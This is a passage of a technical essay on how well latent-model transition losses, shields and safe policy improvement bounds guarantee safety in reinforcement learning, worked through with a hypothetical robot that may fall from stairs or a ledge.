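Suppose the robot completes $n$ independent episodes without a certain kind of failure. If the true failure probability per episode is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^n$. This chance equals 0.05 when $q$ is about $3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So a developer who has seen no failures in $n$ episodes can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

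After 334 episodes without a fall from the ledge, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.9% per episode, while the true figure is 0.05%. When there are no failures, this limit is much tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality. After 600 such episodes it is 0.5%, compared with Hoeffding's 5%. But to show with the same confidence that a failure probability is below one in a million still takes three million episodes without a failure, which is almost a year at 100 steps per episode and ten steps per second.

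The limit applies to the combined probability that the robot reaches the ledge and then falls. If the robot never went onto the ledge in those 334 episodes, the developer can conclude that it goes there in fewer than 0.9% of episodes, but has learned nothing about how likely it is to fall once it is there.

### A bound for individual states

Some published guarantees do cover individual states. Delgrange and colleagues consider two real states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that share a latent state, and bound the difference between their values:

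$$|V(s_1)-V(s_2)| \;\le\; \frac{B}{\xi_{\bar\pi}(s_1)}+\frac{B}{\xi_{\bar\pi}(s_2)}$$

Here $B$ is the average bound, $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$. Both states have the same value in the latent model, so their real values differ by at most the sum of their gaps from that latent value. As with the initial-state bound, each gap is at most $B$ divided by the state's share of visits.

From this they conclude that states with the same embedding have close values when the loss is small enough. Delgrange and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on hierarchical controllers, say the same of any states that share a latent state. But how small the loss has to be depends on the rarer state. Suppose the ledge, where the robot spends 1 in 100,000 of its steps, shares a latent state with a strip of floor where it spends 1 in 10. The inverses of these fractions are 100,000 and 10. With the true loss of 0.000005 and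 $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the difference between the two values is 49.5, although they can't differ by more than 1. With a loss of 0.2, the bound is about two million.

The bound is little better for frequently visited states. The shares of two different states add up to at most 1, so their inverses add up to at least 4. At a loss of 0.2 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is therefore at least 79 for any pair of states in any environment.

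The bound also fails at the states where the model is wrong. A state with share $\xi$ and error $e$ contributes $\xi e$ to the loss. Dividing by $\xi$ gives $e$ again, and the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ then multiplies it by 99. If the model's one-step error at a state is more than about 0.01, the bound at that state exceeds 1, no matter how often the robot visits it.

In a continuous state space, a single state usually has a share of zero, so the formula divides by zero. All five of the 2021 control tasks have continuous states. The argument still limits the average gap over a region.

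For a failure that is settled within the episode, the coupling argument gives a much better result. The fall probability from a given state until the next reset is wrong by at most

$$\frac{L}{\xi_{\bar\pi}(s_{reset})\;\Pr(\text{an episode includes the state})}$$

because the errors after the first visit to the state are part of the errors of the whole episode. For the ledge this gives 0.000005 / (0.01 × 0.001) = 0.5, which is the true gap. So some of the trouble with the published bound is slack that a better proof removes. But even the better bound is below 1 only if the loss is under 0.00001, the ledge's share of steps. At the surrogate's floor of 0.0198, it is 1,980.

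### When the average is enough

It is reasonable to reply that an error about the ledge can hardly change the policy's risk if the policy almost never goes there, since the developer built the latent model to predict how that one policy behaves. Delgrange and colleagues give essentially this reason for averaging over the states that the latent policy visits in the real environment. They want to compare the policy's behaviour in the environment with its behaviour in the model, and a small average means the gap is small at the states the policy is likely to visit.

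The coupling argument makes this precise. The real run and the simulated run can come apart while the robot is outside a region $G$, or while it is inside, and they can come apart inside only if the robot enters the region in the first place. Therefore

$$|p-\bar p| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t<\tau,\; s_t\notin G} e(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \Pr(\text{the robot enters } G)$$

where $p$ and $\bar p$ are again the real and model probabilities of a fall during an episode. This holds however bad the model is inside $G$. The robot enters the ledge in one episode out of 1,000 and the model is exact everywhere else, so its fall probability is off by at most 0.001. If the developer wants to know whether a risk of about 2% is acceptable, they can ignore the ledge.

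The defence holds only if the policy, the building and the distribution of starting states are the same ones used to compute the loss, the risk is that of a whole episode, and the tolerated risk is large compared with the right-hand side of the formula. In practice, each of these conditions can fail.

Suppose that a fall on the stairs only scratches the robot but a fall from the ledge destroys it, and that the owner will accept at most one destroyed robot in 10,000 episodes. The real rate is five in 10,000, but in the model the rate is zero. For the coupling bound to guarantee the owner's limit, the developer would need to show that the loss is below 0.000001, which is far under the surrogate's floor. Testing the robot directly would work better. By the rule of three, 30,000 episodes without a fall from the ledge would be enough, which would take about three and a half days. But in this building,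 those episodes would destroy about 15 robots on average. A developer with a simulator could instead search for the rare failures there.

The defence also fails when someone needs a guarantee from a given state onward. If a person puts the robot down on the ledge, or an operator has to decide whether a robot already there should continue, the probability of a fall is 0.5 but the model predicts 0. The rarity of reaching the ledge, one episode in 1,000, no longer helps, and neither does the bound from the initial state, since it covers only the start of an episode.

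The worst case is when the model is used to choose new actions. A planner that compares the two routes in the latent model finds a 2% risk on the stairs and no risk on the ledge. If it sends the robot over the ledge every time, the real fall probability rises from 2% to 50%. The entry probability of 0.001 applied to the old policy, and any change of policy can expose errors in the same way. Planners are particularly prone to this because they look for routes with a low predicted risk, and the prediction may be low because the model is wrong. Delgrange and colleagues restrict their guarantees to the latent policy, including in their 2023 method.

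### Does the model know which states are unsafe?

All of these bounds assume that the embedding preserves labels. Delgrange and colleagues (2024) assume that the embedding "perfectly captures" the target and bad states, and say that a labelling function, which assigns labels to real states, easily meets this assumption.

That is true when the rule is known and uses only information in the state. In the 2021 method, the encoder sets the label bits by applying the rule to the real state. For a pendulum, the rule checks whether the angle is within 60 degrees of upright. For a simulated lunar lander, it checks for conditions such as an unsafe angle or landing too fast. Such a rule works equally well in states the system has never visited, so here the assumption holds by construction. However, the labels take up part of the latent state, including seven of the 13 bits in Acrobot, a task with a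 two-jointed pendulum.

A learned abstraction can reproduce a label correctly even if the rule that defines the label is wrong. The published rule for the cart and pole counts the cart's position as safe if it is below 1.5 and the pole's angle as safe if it is below 0.15 radians. Both quantities can be negative, so, read literally, the rule counts a cart far to the left as safe, and also a pole leaning far to the left. This may only be a slip in the paper's table, but a model checker would accept the rule either way.

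The assumption depends on data when nobody can write the rule down. A robot with a camera may need a classifier to recognise a fall, and the classifier learns from pictures of states that a robot has visited. If those pictures show only falls on the stairs, the classifier may not recognise a fall from the ledge. A designer's list of hazards can have the same gap, since people tend to list the hazards they have seen. Some conditions, such as a crack in the ledge that no sensor detects, don't show in the state at all.

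A definition such as "a state from which the robot can no longer avoid falling" is also difficult to apply, because whether a state qualifies depends on the transition probabilities, which the developer doesn't know. It is safer to label only the fall itself and use the model checker to compute which states lead to it, although the result then depends on how accurate the model's transitions are.

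Labelling errors may not show up in the transition loss. Suppose a safe crossing of the ledge and a fall from it both end on the lower floor, and the classifier labels the robot "upright" in both cases. The embedding maps both outcomes to the same latent state, so a latent model trained with it learns that crossing the ledge always leads to "lower floor, upright". This prediction matches the embedded data perfectly, so the model has zero transition error on the ledge even though it gives a fall zero probability. More data with the same labels would not reveal the mistake.

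We can account for such errors in the coupling bound by adding the probability that an episode includes at least one mislabelled state. To estimate that probability, the developer needs an independent check on the labels, such as a person who watches recordings of the episodes. If that person watches 334 episodes and finds no mistakes, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.9% on the share of episodes with a mislabelled state, which is 18 times the real probability of a fall from the ledge.

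## How does a shield change the states visited, and what happens to the bound?

A developer who finds a 2% chance of a fall too high might add a shield that takes its risk estimates from the latent model. The shield changes the robot's actions and therefore the states it visits. But the transition loss is an average over the states the robot visited before the shield was added, so its implications for the shielded policy depend on how much the robot's visits have changed.

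### The density ratio

Let $\xi_{old}(s,a)$ and $\xi_{new}(s,a)$ be the shares of steps at which the robot is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, before and after the developer adds the shield. The density ratio is

$$w(s,a) = \frac{\xi_{new}(s,a)}{\xi_{old}(s,a)}$$

A ratio of 3 means that the shielded policy visits that state and action three times as often. The shield changes neither the latent model nor the building, so the one-step errors $e(s,a)$ stay the same and only their weights change:

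$$L_{new} = \sum_{s,a}\xi_{old}(s,a)\,w(s,a)\,e(s,a) \;\le\; w_{max}\,L_{old}$$

The new loss is at most the largest density ratio times the old loss. It is often much smaller than this bound, because the largest ratio may occur where the model is accurate. But the old loss doesn't show where the errors are, and if they all lie where the ratio is largest, the new loss equals the bound.

If the shielded policy visits states that the old policy never visited, the ratio there is infinite, and the old loss does not bound the new one.

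### Removing actions and rescaling the rest

The simplest kind of shield deletes the blocked actions and rescales the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. Suppose a policy turns left with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.4 and goes forward with probability 0.1, and the shield blocks going forward. The first two probabilities become 0.556 and 0.444, so both grow by a factor of 1/0.9. If the old policy gave the blocked actions a total probability of at most $\beta$ in every state, no action's probability grows by more than a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$ in one step.

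Over many steps these factors multiply. The probability of a particular run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and the shield affects only the action probabilities. A run of $H$ steps can therefore become more likely by a factor of at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{H}$$

The same limit applies to the expected number of visits to any state and action within those $H$ steps. Over 100 steps, the factor is about 2.7 for $\beta = 0.01$ and about 37,600 for $\beta = 0.1$. If the shield also changes the average episode length, the share of steps spent on each state and action needs a further correction.

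The second figure can arise in a long corridor with 100 side doors. At each door, the old policy leaves the corridor with probability 0.1, so it reaches the far end about once in 37,600 attempts. With a shield that blocks all the doors, the robot reaches the far end every time. The developer probably has no data from there, even though the shield removed only an action that the policy rarely took.

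For most shields the factor should be smaller than this, because the exponent only needs to count the steps at which the shield can block an action. If a robot has at most three such steps in an episode, the factor for $\beta = 0.1$ is 1.37.

### Fallback controllers

Many shields replace a blocked action with one from a fallback controller, which might make a robot brake or reverse. If the old policy never reversed, the density ratio for reversing is infinite. The latent model still predicts what happens when the robot reverses, but this prediction had no weight in the measured loss, so it could be completely wrong.

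Some random exploration in the old policy makes the ratio finite, though it can still be large. Suppose the policy picks one of four actions at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes its preferred action. Each of the three non-preferred actions then has a probability of 0.0125. If the shield replaces the preferred action with one of them, that action's probability rises to 0.975, which is 78 times its old value. After two such replacements in a row, the factor is about 6,100.

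### A shield for the stairs and the ledge

Suppose the developer gives the robot a shield with a risk limit of 0.01. In the latent model, the robot falls on the stairs with probability 0.02 and on the ledge with probability 0. The shield blocks the stairs and allows the ledge, so the robot now crosses the ledge in every episode.

| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes that use the ledge | 0.001 | 1 |
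| Predicted fall probability | 0.01998 | 0 |
| Real fall probability | 0.02048 | 0.5 |
| Transition loss | 0.000005 | 0.005 |
| Coupling bound | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The shield made the robot about 24 times as likely to fall, while the predicted risk dropped to zero. The shield blocked an action that had probability 0.999, so the density ratio is $1/(1-0.999) = 1{,}000$, and the transition loss grew by exactly this factor. The new coupling bound again equals the gap between the real and predicted probabilities.

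In principle, the developer could have predicted this by multiplying the old coupling bound by 1,000. The result, 0.5, would have been a clear warning, but calculating it requires the true loss. The surrogate transition loss, which is at least 0.0198 in this building, would give a bound of at least 1,980, and the bounds for good shields would be similarly useless. Measuring the loss again under the shield would expose the problem, but the robot would fall in half of the episodes used for the measurement.

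Now suppose the model gives the ledge a fall probability of 0.3, which is still wrong, and the risk limit is 0.05. This shield blocks the ledge and permits the stairs. The probability of taking the stairs grows by a factor of only 1.001, and the robot stays on a route it has used in almost every episode. The real fall probability decreases from 0.02048 to 0.02. The transition loss decreases from 0.000002 to 0, because the robot no longer visits the only place where the model is wrong.

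So a shield can work well with inaccurate probabilities, as long as each estimate is on the correct side of the limit. The new loss excludes errors at blocked actions, and the density ratio multiplies only the errors that remain. The developer can't use the old loss to tell which of these two shields they have, since it is tiny for both. Knowing how often the robot has used the routes that the shield leaves open would help more.

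### Limiting each change of policy

*Deep SPI* approaches the same problem by restricting how far a new policy may depart from the one that collected the data. SPI stands for safe policy improvement, a line of research on guaranteeing that a new policy doesn't earn much less reward than its predecessor. These guarantees therefore apply to falls only if the reward accounts for them.

Delgrange and colleagues begin with an environment divided into four regions. In the first region, one action leads to a second region and then to a fourth, where the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step. Another action leads to a third region, where every reward is negative. The old policy almost never takes that action, so errors about the third region barely affect the losses, and the learned model wrongly includes a state there with a reward of 20. The best policy according to the model therefore goes straight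 to the third region. The problem is the same as in the ledge example, except that the model has a false reward instead of a false safety estimate.

The other example concerns the embedding. An agent arrives in state B with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise in state A. The old policy almost always takes an action that works equally well in both, so the embedding maps them to one latent state. Exploration then reveals another action, which gives a reward of $2$ in A but $-2/\varepsilon$ in B. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, always taking this action gives an average reward of $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2$. A shield that receives only the latent state can't distinguish A from B either, so it can't block the action in B without also blocking it in A.

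The proposed remedy is a neighbourhood of permitted policies. For a constant $C$ between 1 and 2, a new policy $\pi'$ is in the neighbourhood of $\pi$ if

$$2-C \;\le\; \frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} \;\le\; C$$

for every state and every action that $\pi$ can take, and if both policies can take exactly the same actions in each state. At $C = 1.005$, an update can change each action's probability by at most 0.5% of its current value.

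Delgrange and colleagues first prove that this restriction doesn't prevent learning. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. An agent that repeatedly makes the best update within the neighbourhood then never gets worse, and its value converges to the optimum. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the true advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice.

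The next theorem concerns the learned model. Let $D$ be the largest ratio between the new and old action probabilities. The theorem bounds the difference between the new policy's real return and its return in the model by

$$\frac{1}{\xi_{old}(s_{reset})}\cdot\frac{L_R/\gamma + K_V L}{1/D-\gamma}$$

where both losses come from the old policy's visits. For a discounted fall probability, the reward loss drops out and $K_V$ becomes 1. With $D = 1$, the formula is then the initial-state bound for a single policy.

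The denominator combines the multiplying factors from the previous sections. Each step can multiply the density ratio by $D$, while the discount multiplies the weight of each successive step by $\gamma$. The sum $D + \gamma D^2 + \gamma^2 D^3 + \dots$ equals $1/(1/D-\gamma)$, which is finite only if $D$ is below $1/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $D$ must be below about 1.0101. The sum is then 100 for an unchanged policy ($D = 1$), about 199 for $D = 1.005$ and 10,100 for $D = 1.01$.

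The theorem on safe policy improvement follows from applying this bound to both the new policy and the old one. The real improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus an error term $\zeta$, the sum of the two bounds. For the robot, with the true loss of 0.000005 and $D = 1.005$, $\zeta$ is $0.0005 \times (199 + 100)$, or about 0.15. The theorem therefore guarantees a reduction in risk only if the model predicts a fall of more than about 0.15, but the total risk is only 0.02.

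*Deep SPI* also bounds the probability that two states sharing a latent state differ in value by more than $\varepsilon$, when both are drawn from the old policy's stationary distribution. An older bound, from Gelada and colleagues, divides by each state's share of visits, which may be zero. For the robot with an unchanged policy and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability in the *Deep SPI* theorem is at most about 0.02. The ledge accounts for 0.00001 of the robot's steps, so it could easily be among the exceptions.

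These guarantees are weak for the robot, but the neighbourhood is still useful because it forces change to be gradual. Under the shield, the probability of taking the ledge jumped from 0.001 to 1. With updates limited to $C = 1.005$, that probability would take about 1,250 updates to reach 0.5. If the robot collects new data after each update, its falls from the ledge will show up in the data well before it takes the ledge in every episode.

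### The Deep SPI experiments

The algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set factor. Training the embedding also changes the policy, because the policy chooses actions from latent states. DeepSPI therefore subtracts the model's errors from the advantage before PPO applies its limit. The older DeepMDP method adds the errors separately, so training to reduce them can move the policy out of the neighbourhood.

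Delgrange and colleagues tested the embedding in a small maze based on their second example. The agent randomly enters one of two corridors. Moving up from the last cell earns a large reward in one corridor and a large penalty in the other. PPO mapped the two last cells to the same latent state and learned to avoid moving up in both, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI mapped them to different latent states and earned about 8.

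They then compared DeepSPI with PPO and DeepMDP on Atari games. To make the games less predictable, they repeated the previous action with probability 0.3 and started each episode after a number of idle frames. DeepSPI had the best aggregate score on the standard set of 57 games, and it did better than PPO on 41 of the 61 games in the full suite. Its transition loss was about 0.14 lower than DeepMDP's on average across games, with no significant difference in reward loss. A DeepSPI run took about an hour, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

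These are good results for a learning algorithm, but they provide little evidence for the guarantees. In the maze, the researchers set PPO's limit so that $C$ was below $1/\gamma$. For Atari, they kept the default settings of CleanRL, a public implementation of PPO, whose usual limit for Atari allows ratios of up to 1.1. With CleanRL's usual discount of 0.99, the theorems require ratios below 1.0101, so they probably don't cover these runs. PPO also discourages larger changes without ruling them out.

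The DreamSPI variant tests the use of the model more directly by training the policy entirely on trajectories the model generates. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of PPO and DeepMDP. The researchers attribute the lower score to the amount of data such training needs.

### Why a shield falls outside the neighbourhood

A shield that blocks an action sets that action's probability to zero. The ratio is then below $2-C$, whatever $C$ is, and the shielded policy can no longer take every action the old one could. None of the theorems in *Deep SPI*, as stated, covers such a change.

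The bound on the model's error can still be extended to a shield that deletes actions and rescales the rest, provided that $1/(1-\beta)$ is below $1/\gamma$, that is, $\beta$ is below $1-\gamma$. Its proof uses the upper limit on the ratio and requires that the new policy take no new actions, but it doesn't use the lower limit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a shield with $\beta = 0.005$ doubles the bound, and one with $\beta = 0.01$ makes it infinite. (The earlier factor of 2.7 for $\beta = 0.01$ is finite because it covers only 100 steps.) The robot's shield, with $\beta = 0.999$ at the junction, is far outside this range.

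The convergence theorem can't be extended in this way. If an action has probability zero, multiplying that probability by any permitted ratio leaves it at zero, so later updates within the neighbourhood can never restore the action.

Gradually reducing a dangerous action's probability instead of blocking the action would stay within the neighbourhood, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a shield. At $C = 1.005$, reducing the probability from 0.1 to 0.001 takes about 920 updates, and the robot keeps taking the action in the meantime.

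### Blocked actions yield no data

Suppose the building also has a ramp, where the robot falls with probability 0.001. The robot has tried it three times and happened to fall once, so the model estimates a risk of one in three. The shield therefore blocks the ramp, and the block is permanent because the robot never tries the ramp again and the estimate never changes.

When the shield mistakenly permits an action, the error tends to be corrected, but only after the robot has failed. If the robot crosses the ledge in every episode, it will very likely fall within the first ten, and the next version of the model will include those falls. When the shield mistakenly blocks an action, the robot never tries it and so collects no evidence of the mistake. Even if the developer keeps updating the model, the remaining errors will therefore tend to be overestimates of risk at blocked actions.

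The transition loss doesn't reveal these errors either. Measured under the shielded policy, it gives blocked actions zero weight, so it can be zero even when the model is wrong about the ramp by a factor of more than 300. The bound on the shielded policy's risk is still correct, but the developer misses a better and possibly safer policy, since the ramp's real risk is a twentieth of the risk on the stairs.

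### Experiments with an adaptive shield

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for a developer who knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. Its experience is also used to estimate the transition probabilities, and every 1,000 episodes a model checker computes a new shield from these estimates. By default the estimates are intervals, and the shield is based on the worst probabilities within them.

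The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action meets this standard, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest. The researchers compared the shielded agent with an unshielded agent that receives a penalty for violations, and with an agent using an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

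Their five environments have between 202 and 2,000 states:

- In *aircraft*, the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In *antlion*, an ant has to get around a predator, and is more likely to slip towards it at close range.
- In *sinkholes*, the agent chooses between several goals and has to avoid holes on the way.
- In *crossroads*, it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at every step.
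- In *gravity*, it collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in.

In most of these, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle shield, and the unshielded agent was generally less safe, by the widest margin in *crossroads* and *gravity*. In *gravity*, the unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% with the adaptive shield. This is good evidence that a shield learned from the agent's own data can work, at least in small environments whose possible transitions are known.

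The visits changed much as expected from the density ratio. Brorholt and colleagues recorded how often the agent visited each state of *antlion* over 10,000 episodes. With the adaptive shields based on intervals, the agent reached the goal along a few narrow paths. It moved more freely around its route with the oracle shield or with no shield, and without a shield it passed close to the predator. A shield based on single estimates instead of intervals kept the agent near its starting point almost all the time.

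The researchers tracked the model's error by averaging the total variation distance over all state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, giving each pair the same weight however often the agent visited it. This error fell most at the first update, after 1,000 episodes, and changed little afterwards. The estimates for frequently visited transitions kept improving, but there were too few of them to affect the average much. A local loss would give these transitions most of the weight. The model can thus become steadily more accurate for the current policy while remaining inaccurate over the environment as a whole. The researchers don't regard this as a failure, since learning a perfect model would require the agent to explore dangerous places that its policy has no need to visit.

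The shield could also prevent useful exploration. It blocks an action when the worst case within the interval is too risky, whether the action is known to be dangerous or simply hasn't been tried often enough. Brorholt and colleagues observed that a conservative shield can therefore cut off large parts of the environment, even if they are safe. Their remedy is to let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, at 5% of steps. When they confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent tended to stop looking once the shield had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in *antlion* and *gravity*. But unshielded exploration weakens the shield's protection considerably, since an episode of 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of including at least one random action that bypasses the shield.

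More frequent updates didn't reliably help, as the final policies' chances of an unsafe episode show.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Antlion | 9.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 0.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

Early updates may give poor results in *aircraft* and *antlion* because the agent gets stuck with a shield based on very little data. Brorholt and colleagues describe something similar in *aircraft*. The agent first finds an imperfect route and uses it often, so the intervals along it become narrow and the route looks safer than the alternatives. The shield then keeps the agent on that route, even if a safer one exists. The final risk of 8.3% is also above the shield's nominal limit of 5%. The shield doesn't count risks the agent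 took earlier in the episode, and in *aircraft* it mostly had to use the weaker rule for states where no action is safe enough.

How many steps ahead the shield assesses risk also matters. In *crossroads*, shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let the agent take the risky road, where 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. At 100 steps or more, the agent always took the safe road. In *gravity*, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward dropped from 24.6 to 1.2.

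### Counting interventions

A density ratio compares individual states and actions, so it can be infinite even if the shield hardly ever acts. For a safety probability there is a simpler comparison. We can run the shielded and unshielded policies side by side with the same random numbers, as in the earlier coupling argument. They behave identically until the shield first intervenes, so their fall probabilities in an episode can differ by at most the probability that it intervenes at all:

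$$|p_{unshielded} - p_{shielded}| \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the shield intervenes during the episode})$$

This holds for any shield, including one with a fallback controller that does things the old policy never did. It also bounds the model's error for the shielded policy. The real and simulated runs can come apart before the first intervention, which the old loss covers, or the shield can intervene. The gap between the real and predicted fall probabilities is therefore at most

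$$\frac{L_{old}}{\xi_{old}(s_{reset})} + \Pr(\text{the shield intervenes during the episode})$$

For the good shield, which blocks the ledge, this gives $0.0002 + 0.001 = 0.0012$. For the bad shield it gives almost 1, because the robot would have taken the stairs in 999 of 1,000 episodes. The density ratio is better suited to shields that intervene often but change little each time. With $\beta = 0.01$, a shield may intervene in 63% of 100-step episodes, but visits to any state grow by a factor of at most 2.7.

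Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use interventions to train a policy that will later run without its shield. During training, the shield hands control to a backup policy whenever a proposed action is riskier than the backup's own choice by more than a threshold $\eta$. For the learning algorithm, each intervention counts as the end of the episode and carries a penalty. If the learned policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in this modified environment, then

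$$\text{unshielded risk} \;\le\; \text{shielded risk} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\text{penalty}}$$

where both risks are discounted probabilities of reaching an unsafe state. The reason is that a policy which often triggers the shield could avoid the penalties by choosing permitted actions, so a nearly optimal policy must trigger it rarely. This assumes that every state has at least one permitted action.

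The experiments illustrate why that assumption matters. Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, to move quickly while keeping one part of its body within a height range. One of their shields used a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. This shield prevented every violation during training, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe without it. They think this is probably because the rule left some states with no permitted action. Shields that planned several steps ahead produced policies that remained safe on their own. In both tasks they tried, training with their method caused far fewer violations than training with standard methods for learning under safety constraints.

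A low intervention rate only shows that the shielded and unshielded risks are similar. If the robot trains with the bad shield, it will learn to choose the ledge by itself. The shield will then never intervene, and the robot will fall in half of all episodes with or without it.

Wagener and colleagues therefore also need to bound the shielded risk, which is at most the backup policy's estimated risk from the start of an episode plus $(\sigma+\eta)/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\sigma$ limits how far the risk estimate for an action can fall short of the value implied by the real outcomes of the next step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a $\sigma$ of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound. For the robot, $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.5 because of the ledge, which would make the bound uninformative. The limit $\sigma$ has to hold for every action in every safe state, so data from the states that one policy visits can't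 establish it.

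## What would a bound that holds at every state and action cost?

A shield can send the robot to places that its old policy almost never visited, and we can learn little about the error there from an average over the old policy's visits. A bound on the global loss, the largest error at any state and action, would still apply there, but it takes far more data to establish, and for some properties no amount of data is enough.

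### What a global loss guarantees

An average can't exceed its largest term, so every policy's local loss is at most the global loss $L_P^\infty$. The coupling bound then becomes

$$|p-\bar p| \;\le\; \frac{L_P^{\infty}}{\text{reset frequency}}$$

In the robot's building, the chance of a reset is 1% at every step whatever the robot does, so the bound is 100 times the global loss for every latent policy. That includes shielded policies, as long as the shield works from the latent state, and policies that a planner chose because they looked safe in the model. The developer doesn't need to compute a density ratio or know which policy will run.

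The drawback is that a large error in one place determines the bound for the whole building. The robot's model is exact everywhere except on the ledge, where its error is 0.5, so the global loss is 0.5 and the bound is 50, even for a policy that always takes the stairs. For the bound to guarantee every policy's fall probability to within 0.05, the error would have to be at most 0.0005 at every state and action.

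### Sampling every latent state and action

We can start with a looser target, an error of 0.05 in each estimate. As before, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 600 samples for a single average at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Now suppose the developer wants an upper limit on the surrogate transition loss for each of $K$ pairs of latent state and action, with all $K$ limits correct at once. The chance that at least one limit is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, which statisticians call the union bound. Each limit may therefore be wrong with probability at most $\delta/K$, and each pair needs

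$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. A latent model with 512 states and 2 actions has 1,024 pairs, and one with 65,536 states and 5 actions has 327,680.

| | Pairs | Samples per pair | Total samples | Time at ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average | 1 | 600 | 600 | 1 minute |
| 512 states, 2 actions | 1,024 | 1,986 | 2.0 million | 2.4 days |
| 65,536 states, 5 actions | 327,680 | 3,140 | 1.0 billion | 3.3 years |

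With more than 300,000 state-action pairs, the extra confidence requires only about five times as many samples per pair as a single average. The total is large because the developer has to sample every pair separately, including those that hardly matter.

The accuracy requirement increases the number of samples much more. An error of 0.0005 is a hundred times smaller than 0.05, so it takes 10,000 times as many samples. That is about 20 billion samples for the smaller model, which would take the robot 64 years to collect, and 10 trillion for the larger one.

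In this building, even those samples wouldn't show that the error is below 0.0005, because the random resets alone make the surrogate at least 0.0198 at every state-action pair. The developer would have to estimate the transition probabilities directly and compare them with the model's.

### Pairs that are hard to reach

These figures assume that the developer can sample any pair at will, as in a simulator that can start from any state. A real robot has to reach a state before it can try an action there. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the probability of a fall on the ledge to within 0.05. With only one pair, $K = 1$, and allowing for errors in both directions replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(2/\delta)$. The bound then requires 738 crossings.

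The original policy crosses the ledge once in 1,000 episodes, so 738 crossings take about 738,000 episodes, or 85 days. In that time the robot would fall from the ledge about 369 times and on the stairs about 14,700 times. A policy that crossed the ledge in every episode would need only 738 episodes, but the robot would still fall from the ledge about 369 times.

### Errors within one latent state

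Even a bound for every pair of latent state and action doesn't bound the global loss, because each latent state contains many real states. Suppose a latent state covers one square metre of floor, including a damaged spot of one square centimetre, a ten-thousandth of the area, where the robot always falls. If the developer starts the robot from 1,986 positions drawn uniformly at random from the square, there is an 82% chance that none of them is on the spot. Any positions that do land on it will barely change the average.

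This is dilution again, on a smaller scale, so the bound also depends on the policy after all. The samples came from all over the square, but a new policy might always cross it along the damaged side, and the limit on the average error over the square wouldn't apply to that policy.

If the real environment has finitely many states, the developer can treat each one separately. The formula above still works, but $K$ now counts real states, so using a small latent model no longer reduces the number of samples needed. In a continuous environment, the developer can't check every state and has to assume some regularity. A common assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means that the difference in a quantity between two states is at most a fixed constant times the distance between them.

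For example, suppose the model's error changes by at most 0.01 when no coordinate of the state changes by more than 1 cm. If the developer tests the model on a grid of points 10 cm apart on the floor, every position is within 5 cm of a tested point in each coordinate, so the error there can be at most 0.05 higher than at that point. A square metre then needs 100 test points. A simulated walking robot may have 11 coordinates, and ten test values for each would give 100 billion points, each needing its own samples.

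The constant also has to come from outside the data, since tests 10 cm apart are likely to miss a spot one centimetre wide. The assumption is least plausible where it matters most, at the edge of the ledge, where moving a centimetre sideways can change the probability of a fall from almost 0 to 1.

### Interval MDPs

Many of the samples required so far are needed because the bound demands the same accuracy everywhere. An interval MDP avoids this by giving each transition an interval that should contain the true probability, instead of a single estimate. For a fall on the stairs, the interval might be 0.01 to 0.04. Transitions with many samples have narrow intervals. For an action that nobody has tried, every interval runs from 0 to 1.

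To build such a model, the developer counts how often each action led to each next state and turns every count into a confidence interval. Brorholt and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality in one of their estimators. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution and is much narrower for rare events. If the robot falls 20 times in 1,000 attempts, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.012 to 0.031, while the Hoeffding interval is 0 to 0.063.

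The intervals for all $\psi$ transitions have to be correct at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. By the union bound again, this holds if each interval is wrong with probability at most $\delta/\psi$.

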